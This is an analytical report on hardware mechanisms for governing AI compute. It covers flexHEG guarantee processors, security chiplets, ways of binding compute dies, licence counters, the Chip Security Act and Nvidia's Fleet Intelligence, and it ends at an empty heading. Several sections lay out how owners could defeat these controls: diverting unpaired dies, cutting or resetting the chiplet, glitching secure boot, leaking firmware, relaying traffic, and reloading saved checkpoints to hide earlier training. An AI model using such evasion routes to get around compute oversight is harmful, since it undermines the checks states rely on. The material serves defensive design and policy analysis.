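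Networking limits work because training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. An accelerator allowed to connect to only a few others is still useful for small jobs. Records of computation need not reveal much about the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes combining records from many accelerators into a single claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations.

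### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, would support all four mechanisms with two additions to an AI chip. A guarantee processor checks the data and instructions that pass between the chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and erases their secrets if someone breaks in. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The alarm circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

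The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so a firmware update can change them. Anyone from the owner alone to a group of states could have the power to approve changes. The guarantee processor might also block the AI chip unless it receives an update every three months or so, which would work like an expiring licence. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can check it for backdoors.

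Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. Time is a harder constraint. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. If manufacturers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the replacement would finish between late 2028 and early 2033, well after the proposal's 2027 target. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider add-on parts for existing accelerators, although an attacker could separate these more easily.

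### The single-chip assumption

The case for building a security function into a single chip has four premises:

1. The factory makes the security function together with the compute circuits.
2. The security function sees what the compute circuits do.
3. Nobody can remove the security function and leave the compute circuits working.
4. The security function runs only authorised firmware.

If all four assumptions are true, a signed record describes real work and an expired licence really stops that work. FlexHEG relies less on the first and third because its enclosure holds separate parts together. It still needs the right parts to reach the assembly line, because the enclosure protects whatever is put inside it.

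| Premise | Single-die processor | Example accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Made together | True | False, because the security chiplet is a separate die from another firm |
| Sees the computing | True for whatever the designer connects to it | Mostly false, because the memory connects directly to the compute dies |
| Cannot be removed | True unless the owner can edit the die itself | False if the compute dies start without the security chiplet |
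| Runs only authorised firmware | Depends on secure boot and protection against faults | Depends on the same things, in several dies |

### Diverting dies before assembly

Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the guarantee processor on the same mask as the accelerator makes it harder to divert parts before they have a guarantee processor. A mask is a template the foundry uses to print circuits on a wafer. Every die printed from a set of masks contains everything in the layout, so a thief who takes a tray of compute dies also takes their guarantee processors. Leaving them out would require a new set of masks, which is expensive and hard to hide from the designer.

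If the oversight function is in a separate security chiplet, the compute dies leave the foundry without it. Suppose the integrator orders 200,000 compute dies, two for each of 100,000 accelerators, and the packaging house reports that it spoiled 2% of them during assembly. If those 4,000 dies worked and were stolen, they would be enough for 2,000 accelerators with no security chiplet, or with one that approves everything. The theft would not be obvious from the count alone, because some loss in assembly is normal.

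The thief would still need interposers, memory stacks and access to an advanced packaging line. Inspectors could also count the dies at each step and watch the packaging house destroy the rejects. These measures help, but they make security depend on people carrying out a procedure at several sites for years, rather than on a property of the silicon.

The integrator could keep the advantage of a shared mask by putting the guarantee processor on the compute die's mask, so that each of the two compute dies contained one. Putting it on the input/output die would not have the same effect, because the compute dies, which do the valuable computing, would still leave the foundry without it.

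### What the security chiplet can see and control

A security chiplet in the example accelerator would be poorly placed to record computation. Traffic between the compute dies and the memory does not pass through it, so it would have to rely on the compute dies' own hardware and firmware to report accurately how many operations they had performed.

The "interlock" version of flexHEG does not rely on such answers. Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor directly in the accelerator's data path, and they consider the network controller a promising place for it. In the example accelerator, the closest equivalent is the input/output die, which handles everything that enters or leaves the package. Rubin's links to other accelerators carry less than a fifth as much data as its memory connections, so checking them is more practical. A guarantee processor on the input/output die could enforce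 a networking limit and observe much of a large training run, but it could observe little of a job that fitted inside one accelerator.

Disabling the security function is also different when it sits on a separate chiplet. On a single die, the owner would have to disable a circuit with an ion beam or a similar tool, one accelerator at a time. In the example accelerator, the owner might cut the security chiplet's wires or hold it in reset, without removing it. Licences and networking limits would then have no effect unless the compute dies needed something that only the chiplet could supply.

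Splitting the chip into several dies affects the premise about firmware least. That premise is already doubtful for single chips, because voltage glitches can defeat secure boot. A multi-die package has more firmware to protect, and a licence counter in the security chiplet is of little use if altered firmware lets a compute die run regardless of the count.

### The case for a separate die

A guarantee processor is harder to check when it shares a die with the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne write that deep integration would hinder outside audits and make the design harder to move to other accelerators. They suggest confining the function to dedicated blocks with an open-source design. But an auditor would still have to find those blocks in a very large proprietary die and show that nothing around them interferes with them.

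A separate chiplet could be small and simple, and a factory could make it on an older process, whose larger features are easier to photograph. Two rival states could agree on a public design and a foundry, then each take a random sample and compare the circuits with the published layout. If 1% of the chiplets were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them ($1-0.99^{300}$). The accelerator's designer would not have to reveal anything about the compute dies.

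This is an advantage because the proposal is intended for states that distrust each other, but it makes only the chiplet trustworthy. An audited chiplet can keep an accurate licence counter, but it cannot produce an accurate record of computation if the reports it receives are false. The design involves a trade-off, because a function that is easy to inspect may be easier to avoid than one that is hard to inspect.

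### Verifying past use and limiting future use

How much tamper resistance a package needs depends on whether its owner wants to cheat without getting caught or is willing to break the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne call these adversaries covert and overt. For verifying past use, they consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient against a covert adversary, because inspectors can catch the cheating later.

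Inspectors could check a random sample of accelerators instead of every one. As with the chiplets, checking 300 would probably expose an owner who had tampered with 1% of them. If the owner had tampered with only ten out of 100,000, the chance of detection would be 3%, but ten accelerators are far too few to train one of the largest models. But the inspectors would need seals they could examine reliably and a complete list of the owner's accelerators. An accelerator assembled from diverted dies would have no broken seal or false record to find, because it would not be on the list.

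Tamper evidence cannot enforce a limit on future use. A state that openly abandons an agreement does not care whether inspectors later find broken seals, and it may have finished the training run before they do. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. In a multi-die package, the enclosure has to disable every compute die. If it disables only the security chiplet, the owner may be left with working compute dies and no oversight.

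### The Chip Security Act

The US legislation closest to these proposals is mainly about verification and would require much less than flexHEG. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, aims to detect the smuggling of AI chips. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) still required location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

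By June, the bill offered a choice of methods. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists on-site audits, statements from reliable firms that all the chips are accounted for, location checks through landmark servers, and other methods the Commerce Department finds convincing. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (blocking use outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A firm could therefore comply without a guarantee processor or a tamper-responsive package.

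Later assessments might lead to stricter requirements. Huizenga would have the department study ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating those protections at scale. That estimate would be valuable for multi-die packages, because published descriptions of attacks mostly give the cost of breaking one device.

The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. In November, the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

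### Nvidia's location checks

Nvidia has introduced its own requirement before the law has. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had originally presented the service as optional. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites, but that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties.

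A program on the customer's server collects data about the processors and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location partly from communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that cryptographic attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper, and that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

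The software only monitors processors. TechSpot reports that it cannot disable them, a limit Nvidia intended to ease fears of a kill switch. An owner who controls the server can presumably stop the program, though a sudden stop in reports would give inspectors a reason to visit. The software is suited to verifying honest or cautious customers, but it cannot restrain one who no longer cares how Nvidia responds.

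### Objections from makers and security critics

Chipmakers object that the technology is unproven. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's decision to require its own customers to use location software weakens this objection to software checks, but not to tamper-responsive packages, which no large accelerator is known to have.

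Townhall also warns that restrictions could drive buyers to foreign chips. It compares the bills to US export rules of 1998, after which foreign firms built satellites without American parts. Because the comparison covers three bills together, including outright limits on sales, it is weak evidence of the effect of location checks alone.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that an attacker who found a flaw in a chip's control function could track or disable chips in hospitals and government systems. It made this argument against the 2025 bill, which also called for a study of ways to disable smuggled chips. The June 2026 limits on kill switches therefore address part of the concern. The argument is stronger for flexHEG because its enclosure can destroy the accelerator.

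The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a backdoor that gave the US government access to users' messages. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep the encryption but block the government's access by forging a field that only a 16-bit checksum protected. The Center mistakenly writes that this flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The example is therefore better evidence of a different problem, that owners may defeat a control they do not want.

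The Center also doubts that location data would reveal much. A processor in Singapore might belong to an American cloud company or to a Chinese firm's shell company, and the signal would be the same. Records of who rents the computing power would help, but a location check does not provide them.

Other critics consider the Act too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue its first requirements. It could spend two years on its first study of stronger mechanisms and take two more to require them, so protections against tampering might not become mandatory until four years after the Act passed.

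## Can compute dies be made useless without their security chiplet?

An expiring licence has no effect on the example accelerator if the owner can cut off the security chiplet and keep using the compute dies. Binding is meant to prevent this by making a die unable to work unless one particular other die is present and intact. Phone and server makers have sold parts with similar locks for years, but there is no public evidence that any shipping AI accelerator binds its compute dies to a separate security chiplet. The nearest case is AMD's claim, reported by TechRadar, of "cryptographic binding" for its future Versal TR chips. Makers say little about how the dies in a package check one another, so one could be binding them this way without having announced it.

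### Why a check is not enough

Authentication detects a missing or false security chiplet, while binding makes the compute die unable to work without the right one. Authentication produces a pass or fail result, which some part of the compute die must then act on. Altered firmware could ignore a failed result, and a voltage glitch could change it to a pass. The die would then run normally because it already had everything else it needed. Binding is strongest when the compute die lacks something it needs and can't produce itself, such as a key.

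The strict form of binding, called pairing, ties a compute die to one particular security chiplet. A looser form, class membership, lets the die work with any genuine chiplet of the right type. Class membership is easier for the factory because the parts are interchangeable, but it lets an owner substitute a spare chiplet. It also makes a stolen key more useful, since under pairing the key works in only one package. With class membership, someone who extracts the key from one chiplet can copy it into imitations that every compute die of that model will accept, because a die can't detect that another package is using the same key.

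### A permission signal at start-up

The simplest design connects the security chiplet to each compute die with a single wire. When the power comes on, the compute dies stay in reset, a state in which their circuits do nothing. The security chiplet checks its own firmware and licence, then raises the voltage on each wire to start the dies.

If someone removes the chiplet, the voltage stays low and the compute dies don't start. But a steady voltage contains no secret, so someone could supply it from any other source. The signal also matters only at start-up. An accelerator can run for months without a restart, and an owner whose licence had expired would avoid restarting it.

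### A fresh challenge at intervals

A stronger design makes the compute die ask for permission repeatedly:

1. The compute die sends the security chiplet a new random number and signed measurements of its firmware.
2. The chiplet checks the measurements and its licence, then signs the number together with an allowance of operations.
3. The compute die verifies the signature and adds the allowance to a counter.
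4. The counter falls as the die works. At zero, the die stops until it receives another allowance.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which an outside party signs the licences. The counter starts at zero whenever the power comes on. It counts operations, so the die needs no trusted clock. Petrie estimates that a new 128-bit random number has about a $10^{-25}$ chance of matching one used in any of 36 trillion earlier licences, so old licences are useless.

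Petrie's design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip so that an attacker can't target just one counter. Each block has its own counter and does its own essential job, such as routing data or adding numbers. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The estimate is based on published circuit sizes, and someone would still have to check the layout for useful paths that avoid the blocks.

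In Petrie's original design, the accelerator holds only a public key, so it contains no secret to extract. If the security chiplet did the signing, the private key would be inside the package, where the owner can attack it. Petrie also wants the public key built into the circuit so that nobody can configure it wrongly, but every die printed from the same masks would then accept the same signer. That check would establish class membership but not pairing, which needs something that differs from die to die.

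The security chiplet's workload looks manageable. Serving 10,000 blocks on each of two compute dies would take 20,000 signatures a round, or 20 seconds if the chiplet could make 1,000 a second. That would rule out very short intervals between rounds, but not hourly rounds.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware version of such licences could be ready within a year on chips with secure boot, rollback protection and secure permanent memory, which the H100 appears to have. Petrie warns that firmware-based switches could be vulnerable to physical attacks on a single point of failure.

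### A key that needs both dies

The two dies can also share the job of unlocking the compute die's firmware. At assembly, the compute die generates a random secret $a$ and the security chiplet a random secret $b$. A hash of both gives the key that encrypts the firmware:

$$K = H(a\,\|\,b)$$

At each startup, the dies authenticate each other and set up an encrypted channel. The chiplet checks the compute die's early measurements and sends $b$. The compute die calculates $K$, decrypts its main firmware and runs it. An attacker may be able to make a die skip a comparison by glitching it, but would still need the missing 256-bit secret to decrypt the firmware.

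The weakness is that all the accelerators run the same firmware, even though each has its own $K$. Petrie and Aarne consider a related scheme, in which a PUF in a tamper-resistant enclosure supplies the key to the firmware. They point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the unencrypted firmware only once to unlock every device, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The same is true here. Later releases don't undo the leak, since the old firmware still works. A boot ROM that rejects unencrypted firmware would make the leaked copy harder to load, but this protection again relies only on a check.

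The manufacturer could encrypt calibration data, such as the timing settings for a die's links. These values differ between dies, so a leak from one accelerator would not unlock others. However, the manufacturer tunes every die with the same procedure, and anyone who had that procedure could measure the values again.

Logic locking makes a die's circuit depend on a key. The designer inserts gates that each take one key bit, and a wrong bit makes the gate invert its signal, so the die computes incorrect results. The security chiplet could supply the key at start-up. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) notes that researchers have found weaknesses in many such schemes, and that a compromised key can expose the whole design. In the basic form, the layout determines the correct key, so every die made from the same masks needs the same one,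 and a single leak again unlocks them all.

### The only route for data

Petrie and Aarne suggest that their interlock could be a chiplet beside the accelerator die. In the example accelerator, the security chiplet would sit between the compute dies and the outside world. It would receive each incoming instruction or block of data, check the licence and the destination, then forward the item or drop it. Results would leave the same way. The compute dies would keep their direct connections to memory.

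Removing the security chiplet would immediately cut off the compute dies, whatever firmware they ran. But a substitute that forwarded all traffic would restore the connection, unless the compute dies authenticated the chiplet and encrypted the link. The integrator would also have to close every other path into the compute dies, including the shared test network.

Encryption between accelerators would make an imitation security chiplet less useful. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for forming a cluster, each accelerator's guarantee processor encrypts its session key with the public keys of approved partners. An imitation without an approved key could not read the partners' traffic, so its accelerator could not join their training run. This doesn't stop an owner who replaces the chiplet in every accelerator and connects them to each other.

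### Fuses that name the partner

Fuses can tie a compute die to one specific security chiplet instead of any genuine one. Once the finished package has passed its tests, each compute die reads the security chiplet's certificate and checks that the right manufacturer signed it. The die then burns a hash of the chiplet's public key into its fuses and burns one more fuse to block further changes. At every later start, it compares the chiplet's public key with the stored hash and sends a random challenge that only a chiplet with the matching private key can answer.

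The fuses only record which security chiplet the compute die should be paired with, so the die still needs a mechanism that stops it when the chiplet doesn't match. Blank fuses are also a risk, because whoever gets the die first can choose which chiplet to pair it with. Checking the chiplet's certificate before burning the hash into the fuses limits that choice to genuine chiplets.

### How the designs compare

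The table shows whether the compute dies stop working when the owner attacks each design in its basic form, without altering the compute dies' circuits.

| Design | Chiplet removed | Genuine spare | Imitation | Relay to a genuine chiplet elsewhere | Altered firmware in the compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission signal | Yes, at the next start | No | No | No | Only if the chiplet checks it first |
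| Challenge at intervals | Yes, when the allowance ends | No | Yes | No | Yes, if a circuit enforces the allowance |
| Key that needs both dies | Yes, until the firmware leaks | Yes, until the firmware leaks | Yes, until the firmware leaks | No | Yes, if the encryption detects changes |
| Only route for data | Yes, at once | No | No | No, but the relay must carry all the traffic | No, but the chiplet still controls the traffic |
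| Fuses and a start-up check | Yes, at the next start | Yes | Yes | No | Only with secure boot |

A good package would combine several of these measures. Fuses would identify the partner die, the two dies would agree on a new session key at each startup, and all outside traffic would pass through the chiplet, protected by that key. Spare and imitation chiplets would then fail. A relay to a distant chiplet would still work, but for an accelerator with Rubin's 3.6 terabytes a second of external traffic, it would need the capacity of 36 network links at 800 gigabits a second. The distant chiplet would also still control the traffic, so the owner would gain little beyond making the accelerator appear to be somewhere else.

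The compute die remains the weak point. An owner who can make it skip the comparison with its fuses, or edit the circuit that enforces the result, doesn't need the chiplet. The owner would have to repeat the attack on every accelerator, and Petrie's scattered blocks would multiply the work on each one.

### Paired parts in phones

Apple's *Biometric security* describes how a built-in Touch ID fingerprint sensor is paired with the Secure Enclave, the part of the main chip that handles secrets. At the factory, Apple gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared random key that no other pair has. They use this key to exchange fresh random keys and agree on a session key, which encrypts and authenticates the fingerprint data. The main processor forwards the data but can't read it. A sensor swapped in from another phone lacks the shared key, so the owner loses fingerprint unlocking but can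 still use a passcode.

Apple at first restricted the reuse of many parts, which made repair difficult. Apple (2024) then announced that owners and independent shops could install used genuine parts, which the phone would then calibrate. It also extended its theft lock to parts, so a phone restricts calibration of a component from a locked or lost device. Hackaday's *Apple iOS 18’s New Repair Assistant* (2024) reports that such locks still turn large numbers of working parts into scrap each year.

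Apple has since loosened some restrictions on replacement parts and tightened others. iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies* reports that the iPhone 16 Pro no longer loses features such as automatic brightness when its owner swaps the screen. iFixit credits new repair laws, for which it campaigned. But Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* says that the camera of an iPhone 18 Pro will not work after a part replacement until the owner finishes the repair process or restores the phone. On other models, an uncalibrated part may still work, but less well.

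Security would depend on any service that lets a manufacturer assign a new security chiplet to an existing compute die. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's authorisation key, or could compel the manufacturer to cooperate, could assign an imitation chiplet.

### Locked server processors

AMD's Platform Secure Boot binds a processor to a class of motherboards rather than a single board. AMD told ServeTheHome that its processors leave the factory unlocked. The first motherboard that uses the feature burns fuses that bind the processor to the key the server maker uses to sign its firmware. From then on, the processor works only in motherboards that use the same key.

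ServeTheHome discovered the effect by accident in 2018, when a processor it had tried in a Dell server would no longer work in its other test systems. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* reports that nobody can undo the lock, and that it deters thieves only if they don't have a system from the same maker. The equivalent weakness for AI oversight would be that an owner might have genuine spare security chiplets.

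Some second-hand sellers began to disclose which processors were locked. ServeTheHome objected that the locks shorten the useful life of working hardware. HPE, another server maker, told the site that it burns its key into its own management chip, so the processor can be reused. An accelerator's designer can't do the same, because the compute dies are the valuable part and the lock has to be on them.

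### Repair laws reach the data centre

Colorado's repair law took effect on 1 January 2026. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* says the law prohibits using parts pairing to restrict repair and covers data-centre servers. Proskauer's *Colorado Expands Right to Repair Law* notes that this prohibition has exceptions, and NWIDA's *Colorado and Oregon Pass Right to Repair Laws* lists game consoles among the exempt products.

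In April 2026, a bill to exempt computer equipment for critical infrastructure from Colorado's right-to-repair law passed the state Senate but failed in a House committee. KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026) reports that IBM and Cisco supported the exemption. Its backers argued that repair information would help attackers reverse-engineer vital systems. According to Colorado Politics' *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from Colorado’s ‘right to repair’ law fails* (2026), a retired repairman replied that power plants and department stores use the same routers.

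Binding dies together inside a package probably conflicts little with such laws, since technicians replace a failed accelerator as a whole rather than swapping its dies. Binding the package to one server or circuit board would come much closer to the restrictions legislators had in mind.

### Lost dies and open test modes

The effect on yield depends on when the integrator pairs the dies. Suppose it assigns two compute dies to each security chiplet before assembly, and 1% of all dies fail or get damaged before bonding. The chance that a set of three loses at least one die is $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%. For 100,000 accelerators, the integrator would lose about 5,940 compute dies, of which only 2,000 were bad. Without pairing, it could combine the good dies from broken sets into new ones.

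Pairing after assembly avoids this waste, but the compute dies then travel to the packaging house unpaired, and a thief could divert them. The integrator can deal with both problems by binding in two stages. The compute die's circuits would require a genuine security chiplet from manufacture onward, and the fuses would restrict the die to one particular chiplet after the final test. Stolen compute dies would be useless unless the thief also had genuine chiplets.

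The factory has to test each compute die before pairing it with a security chiplet, so the die needs a mode in which it runs alone, and that mode could be used to bypass the binding between them. The designer could limit the mode to slow or partial operation, require a signed authorisation for each die, and permanently disable the mode with a fuse, but a die stolen before the fuse is blown would still have it.

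### When the security chiplet fails

If compute dies are bound to a security chiplet, the failure of that small, cheap die disables the whole accelerator. If one security chiplet in a thousand failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each would lose 100 a year, or $3 million. A backup chiplet would nearly eliminate random losses, because both chiplets would fail in the same year in only about one accelerator in a million if the failures were independent. But if either chiplet could approve the work, an owner would need to defeat only one of them. If the compute dies required approval from both, losses would double.

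A shared fault is more serious because it could stop every accelerator at once. It might come from a bad firmware update to the security chiplets, or from an attacker who found a way to make them refuse to authorise computation. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed all the keys that sign licences, the chips would be permanently disabled, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, if necessary by carrying the messages on a storage device. Licences that long would also let an owner who had cut off the security chiplet keep computing for several more days.

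## Could one standard governance chiplet serve many accelerators?

Binding makes compute dies depend on a security chiplet, which someone must design and persuade others to trust. One organisation could do this once, publish the interface, and let every accelerator maker buy the same part. This governance chiplet would be a security chiplet that also records, checks or limits the accelerator's work. The idea combines two suggestions from the flexHEG reports. Petrie and Aarne list a standalone chiplet as one possible form of the guarantee processor, and Petrie and colleagues want that processor to be open-source and the same across products.

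### What the chiplet would need

| Requirement | What the standard would have to fix |
|---|---|
| Link | The wiring and message format (UCIe, for example), so that one die fits many packages |
| Position | Which data passes through the chiplet |
| Clock | How the chiplet measures time or use, including after a power cut |
| Keys | A private key for each chiplet, and the public keys of everyone who may approve updates |
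| Updates | How many approvals a change needs, and how the chiplet rejects old versions |
| Power to withhold operation | Something the compute dies need and only the chiplet can supply |

Keeping time on the chiplet is difficult. A counter of processor cycles needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could leave an accelerator idle and save its allowance for later. A real-time clock prevents this, but it needs either a battery or, after every power cut, a trusted time signal.

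The chiplet also needs enough arithmetic power to recompute a random part of an accelerator's result, which tests whether the accelerator did the calculation its owner declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated calculating units) in an Nvidia Blackwell processor, though they say less might be enough. If Blackwell's two dies cover 1,600 square millimetres, a 192nd of that is about 8 square millimetres. The same circuits would take up several times as much space on an older process, which inspectors can photograph more easily, and giving the chiplet more capacity to check accelerators makes it harder to audit.

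### Where should it sit?

FlexHEG's interlock sits on the data path, so data cannot enter or leave without passing through it. An early version, described in *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already required an accelerator's instructions to pass through such a component. An interlock closer to the arithmetic circuits can observe more of the work but must handle far more data.

| Connection | H100, per second | Blackwell Ultra, per second | Rubin, per second |
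|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 TB | 8 TB | 19.2 TB |
| NVLink, to nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 1.8 TB | 3 TB |
| Route to the wider network | 128 GB | Not given | 450 GB |

The H100 figures are from Petrie and Aarne, and the Blackwell Ultra figures are from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). The Rubin figures are lower than Nvidia first advertised. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), Nvidia cut memory bandwidth from 22 terabytes a second and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 terabytes a second in September 2026, without an announcement. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* adds that the network figure rose from 400 to 450 gigabytes a second.

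Memory traffic grew more than sixfold between the H100 and Rubin, while NVLink traffic grew a little over threefold. An interlock on the external links therefore handles a shrinking share of the data an accelerator moves. It is also much easier to build than one on the memory path, because a chiplet on Rubin's NVLink path would need only three UCIe 3.0 connections on each side instead of 19, assuming each connection had 64 wires in each direction.

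| Position | What it can observe | What it misses | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the compute dies, on all external links | Instructions from the host processor, data exchanged with other accelerators | Memory traffic, and whether the compute dies follow the instructions | Everything that enters or leaves |
| In the base die of each memory stack | Model weights and stored results | Data that stays in the compute dies' caches | Access to memory |
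| At the network interface | Traffic with other servers | Traffic over NVLink | Connections to the wider network |
| Off the path | Power use, performance counters, samples of memory | Whatever the accelerator hides or misreports | Nothing, unless binding gives it a hold on the compute dies |

The memory stack is an attractive place for the governance function because every leading accelerator needs one, and an owner who removes the stack loses the memory too. Petrie and Aarne note that memory makers are already trying to add processors to their stacks, and that a trusted processor there could take snapshots of the work in progress. But Rubin has eight stacks, each of which would hold only part of the data, so their processors would have to combine what they recorded. The function would also be a block inside the memory makers' own dies, losing the advantage of a separate chiplet that anyone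 can inspect.

The network interface is the easiest place to add an interlock to existing servers, because operators can replace the network card. But NVLink connects 72 Rubins in one rack, and they can train a model together without sending anything through their network cards, so the interlock would miss that training. ServerNews gives each Rubin $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ four-bit operations a second for training. If a rack achieved 40% of that, it would perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 115 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than $10^{25}$ operations. The largest training runs use far more, so a network interlock could still observe those.

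A monitor off the path is the least disruptive and the easiest to deceive. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the replaceable module that manages a server, which already has access to power readings and might be able to read the accelerator's memory. Those memory readings pass through other components, so an attacker could falsify them. Power readings are harder to fake, but Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training.

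The external links are the best compromise for where to place a standard governance chiplet. An interlock there can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers need to know little about each maker's circuits. In the example accelerator, the chiplet would replace the input/output die or sit between that die and the compute dies.

### Counting operations across a cluster

A chiplet on the external links could help establish how much computation went into a model, even if thousands of accelerators shared the work. A single running total would not be enough, because it can count the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000.

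Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by keeping a separate count for each accelerator. Each interlock attaches its whole list of counts to the data it sends. When data arrives with a count $n'_j$ for accelerator $j$, the receiving interlock keeps the larger number, and the total is the sum over all accelerators:

$$n_j \leftarrow \max(n_j,\, n'_j), \qquad N = \sum_j n_j$$

In the example, A's list has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list covering a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes they exchange.

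An owner could try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. The interlock could therefore block outside data until an auditor has vouched for it or a set time has passed. If each run were limited to $10^{26}$ operations and saved results could be reloaded only after three months, reaching $10^{27}$ would take ten runs and more than two years.

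The need to total operations across a cluster is one of the better arguments for a common standard, because the total is reliable only if every accelerator keeps accurate counts in the same format. But a chiplet on the external links cannot count operations directly. It has to estimate them from instructions, power use or the accelerator's own counters, so a compute die that misreports its work could still make the total wrong.

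### Who approves a change of rules?

If one government or company could update the chiplet on its own, it could control every accelerator containing that chiplet. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chiplet accept an update only if at least $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. Any $n-k+1$ parties can then block an update by refusing to sign. For example, if four of five parties must sign, any two can block an update.

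Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect each major state to insist on a veto. Without one, the others could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by that state. But vetoes would also let the state least worried about a risk limit how strict the rules can be.

FlexHEG's updates expire so that owners cannot keep old rules indefinitely, but expiry creates a new danger. A state that had secretly bypassed the chiplets in its own accelerators could refuse to sign anything and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer signatures extend the existing rules than are needed to change them. With three approvers, every choice has a weakness:

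| Signatures needed for an extension | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| One | An approver secretly keeps the old rules running in its own data centres |
| Two | Two approvers threaten the third with a shutdown |
| Three | Any approver can threaten all the others |

Designers could guard against secret extensions by keeping each approver's signing key in a trusted device that numbers its signatures, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions unnoticed. They could also give every chiplet a permanent minimum set of permissions, such as allowing any work on small clusters. That would limit abuse, but if the permanent part had a flaw, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

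### What a shared design would save

Sharing a design would spread the cost of auditing it. To use invented prices, if a thorough audit cost $20 million and five makers each released three accelerators, auditing 15 separate designs would cost $300 million. Auditing one shared chiplet, then spending $2 million on each accelerator to check how its maker connected the chiplet, would cost $50 million. Checking each accelerator is unavoidable because a sound chiplet achieves little if the compute dies have a connection that bypasses it.

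Designers could also develop a shared chiplet more slowly than the accelerators around it. Aarne and Petrie write that competition pushes chip firms to release products quickly and compromise on security testing, and that buyers cannot easily notice. They also expect governments to struggle to make other firms copy a security function built into one maker's proprietary circuits. A separate die with a published interface avoids that problem.

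The strongest reason for a standard governance chiplet is trust between states. An open-source root of trust such as Caliptra could be a starting point, but a published design can still contain a deliberate weakness that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards in this way. They suggest that rival states design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another.

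### One flaw in every accelerator

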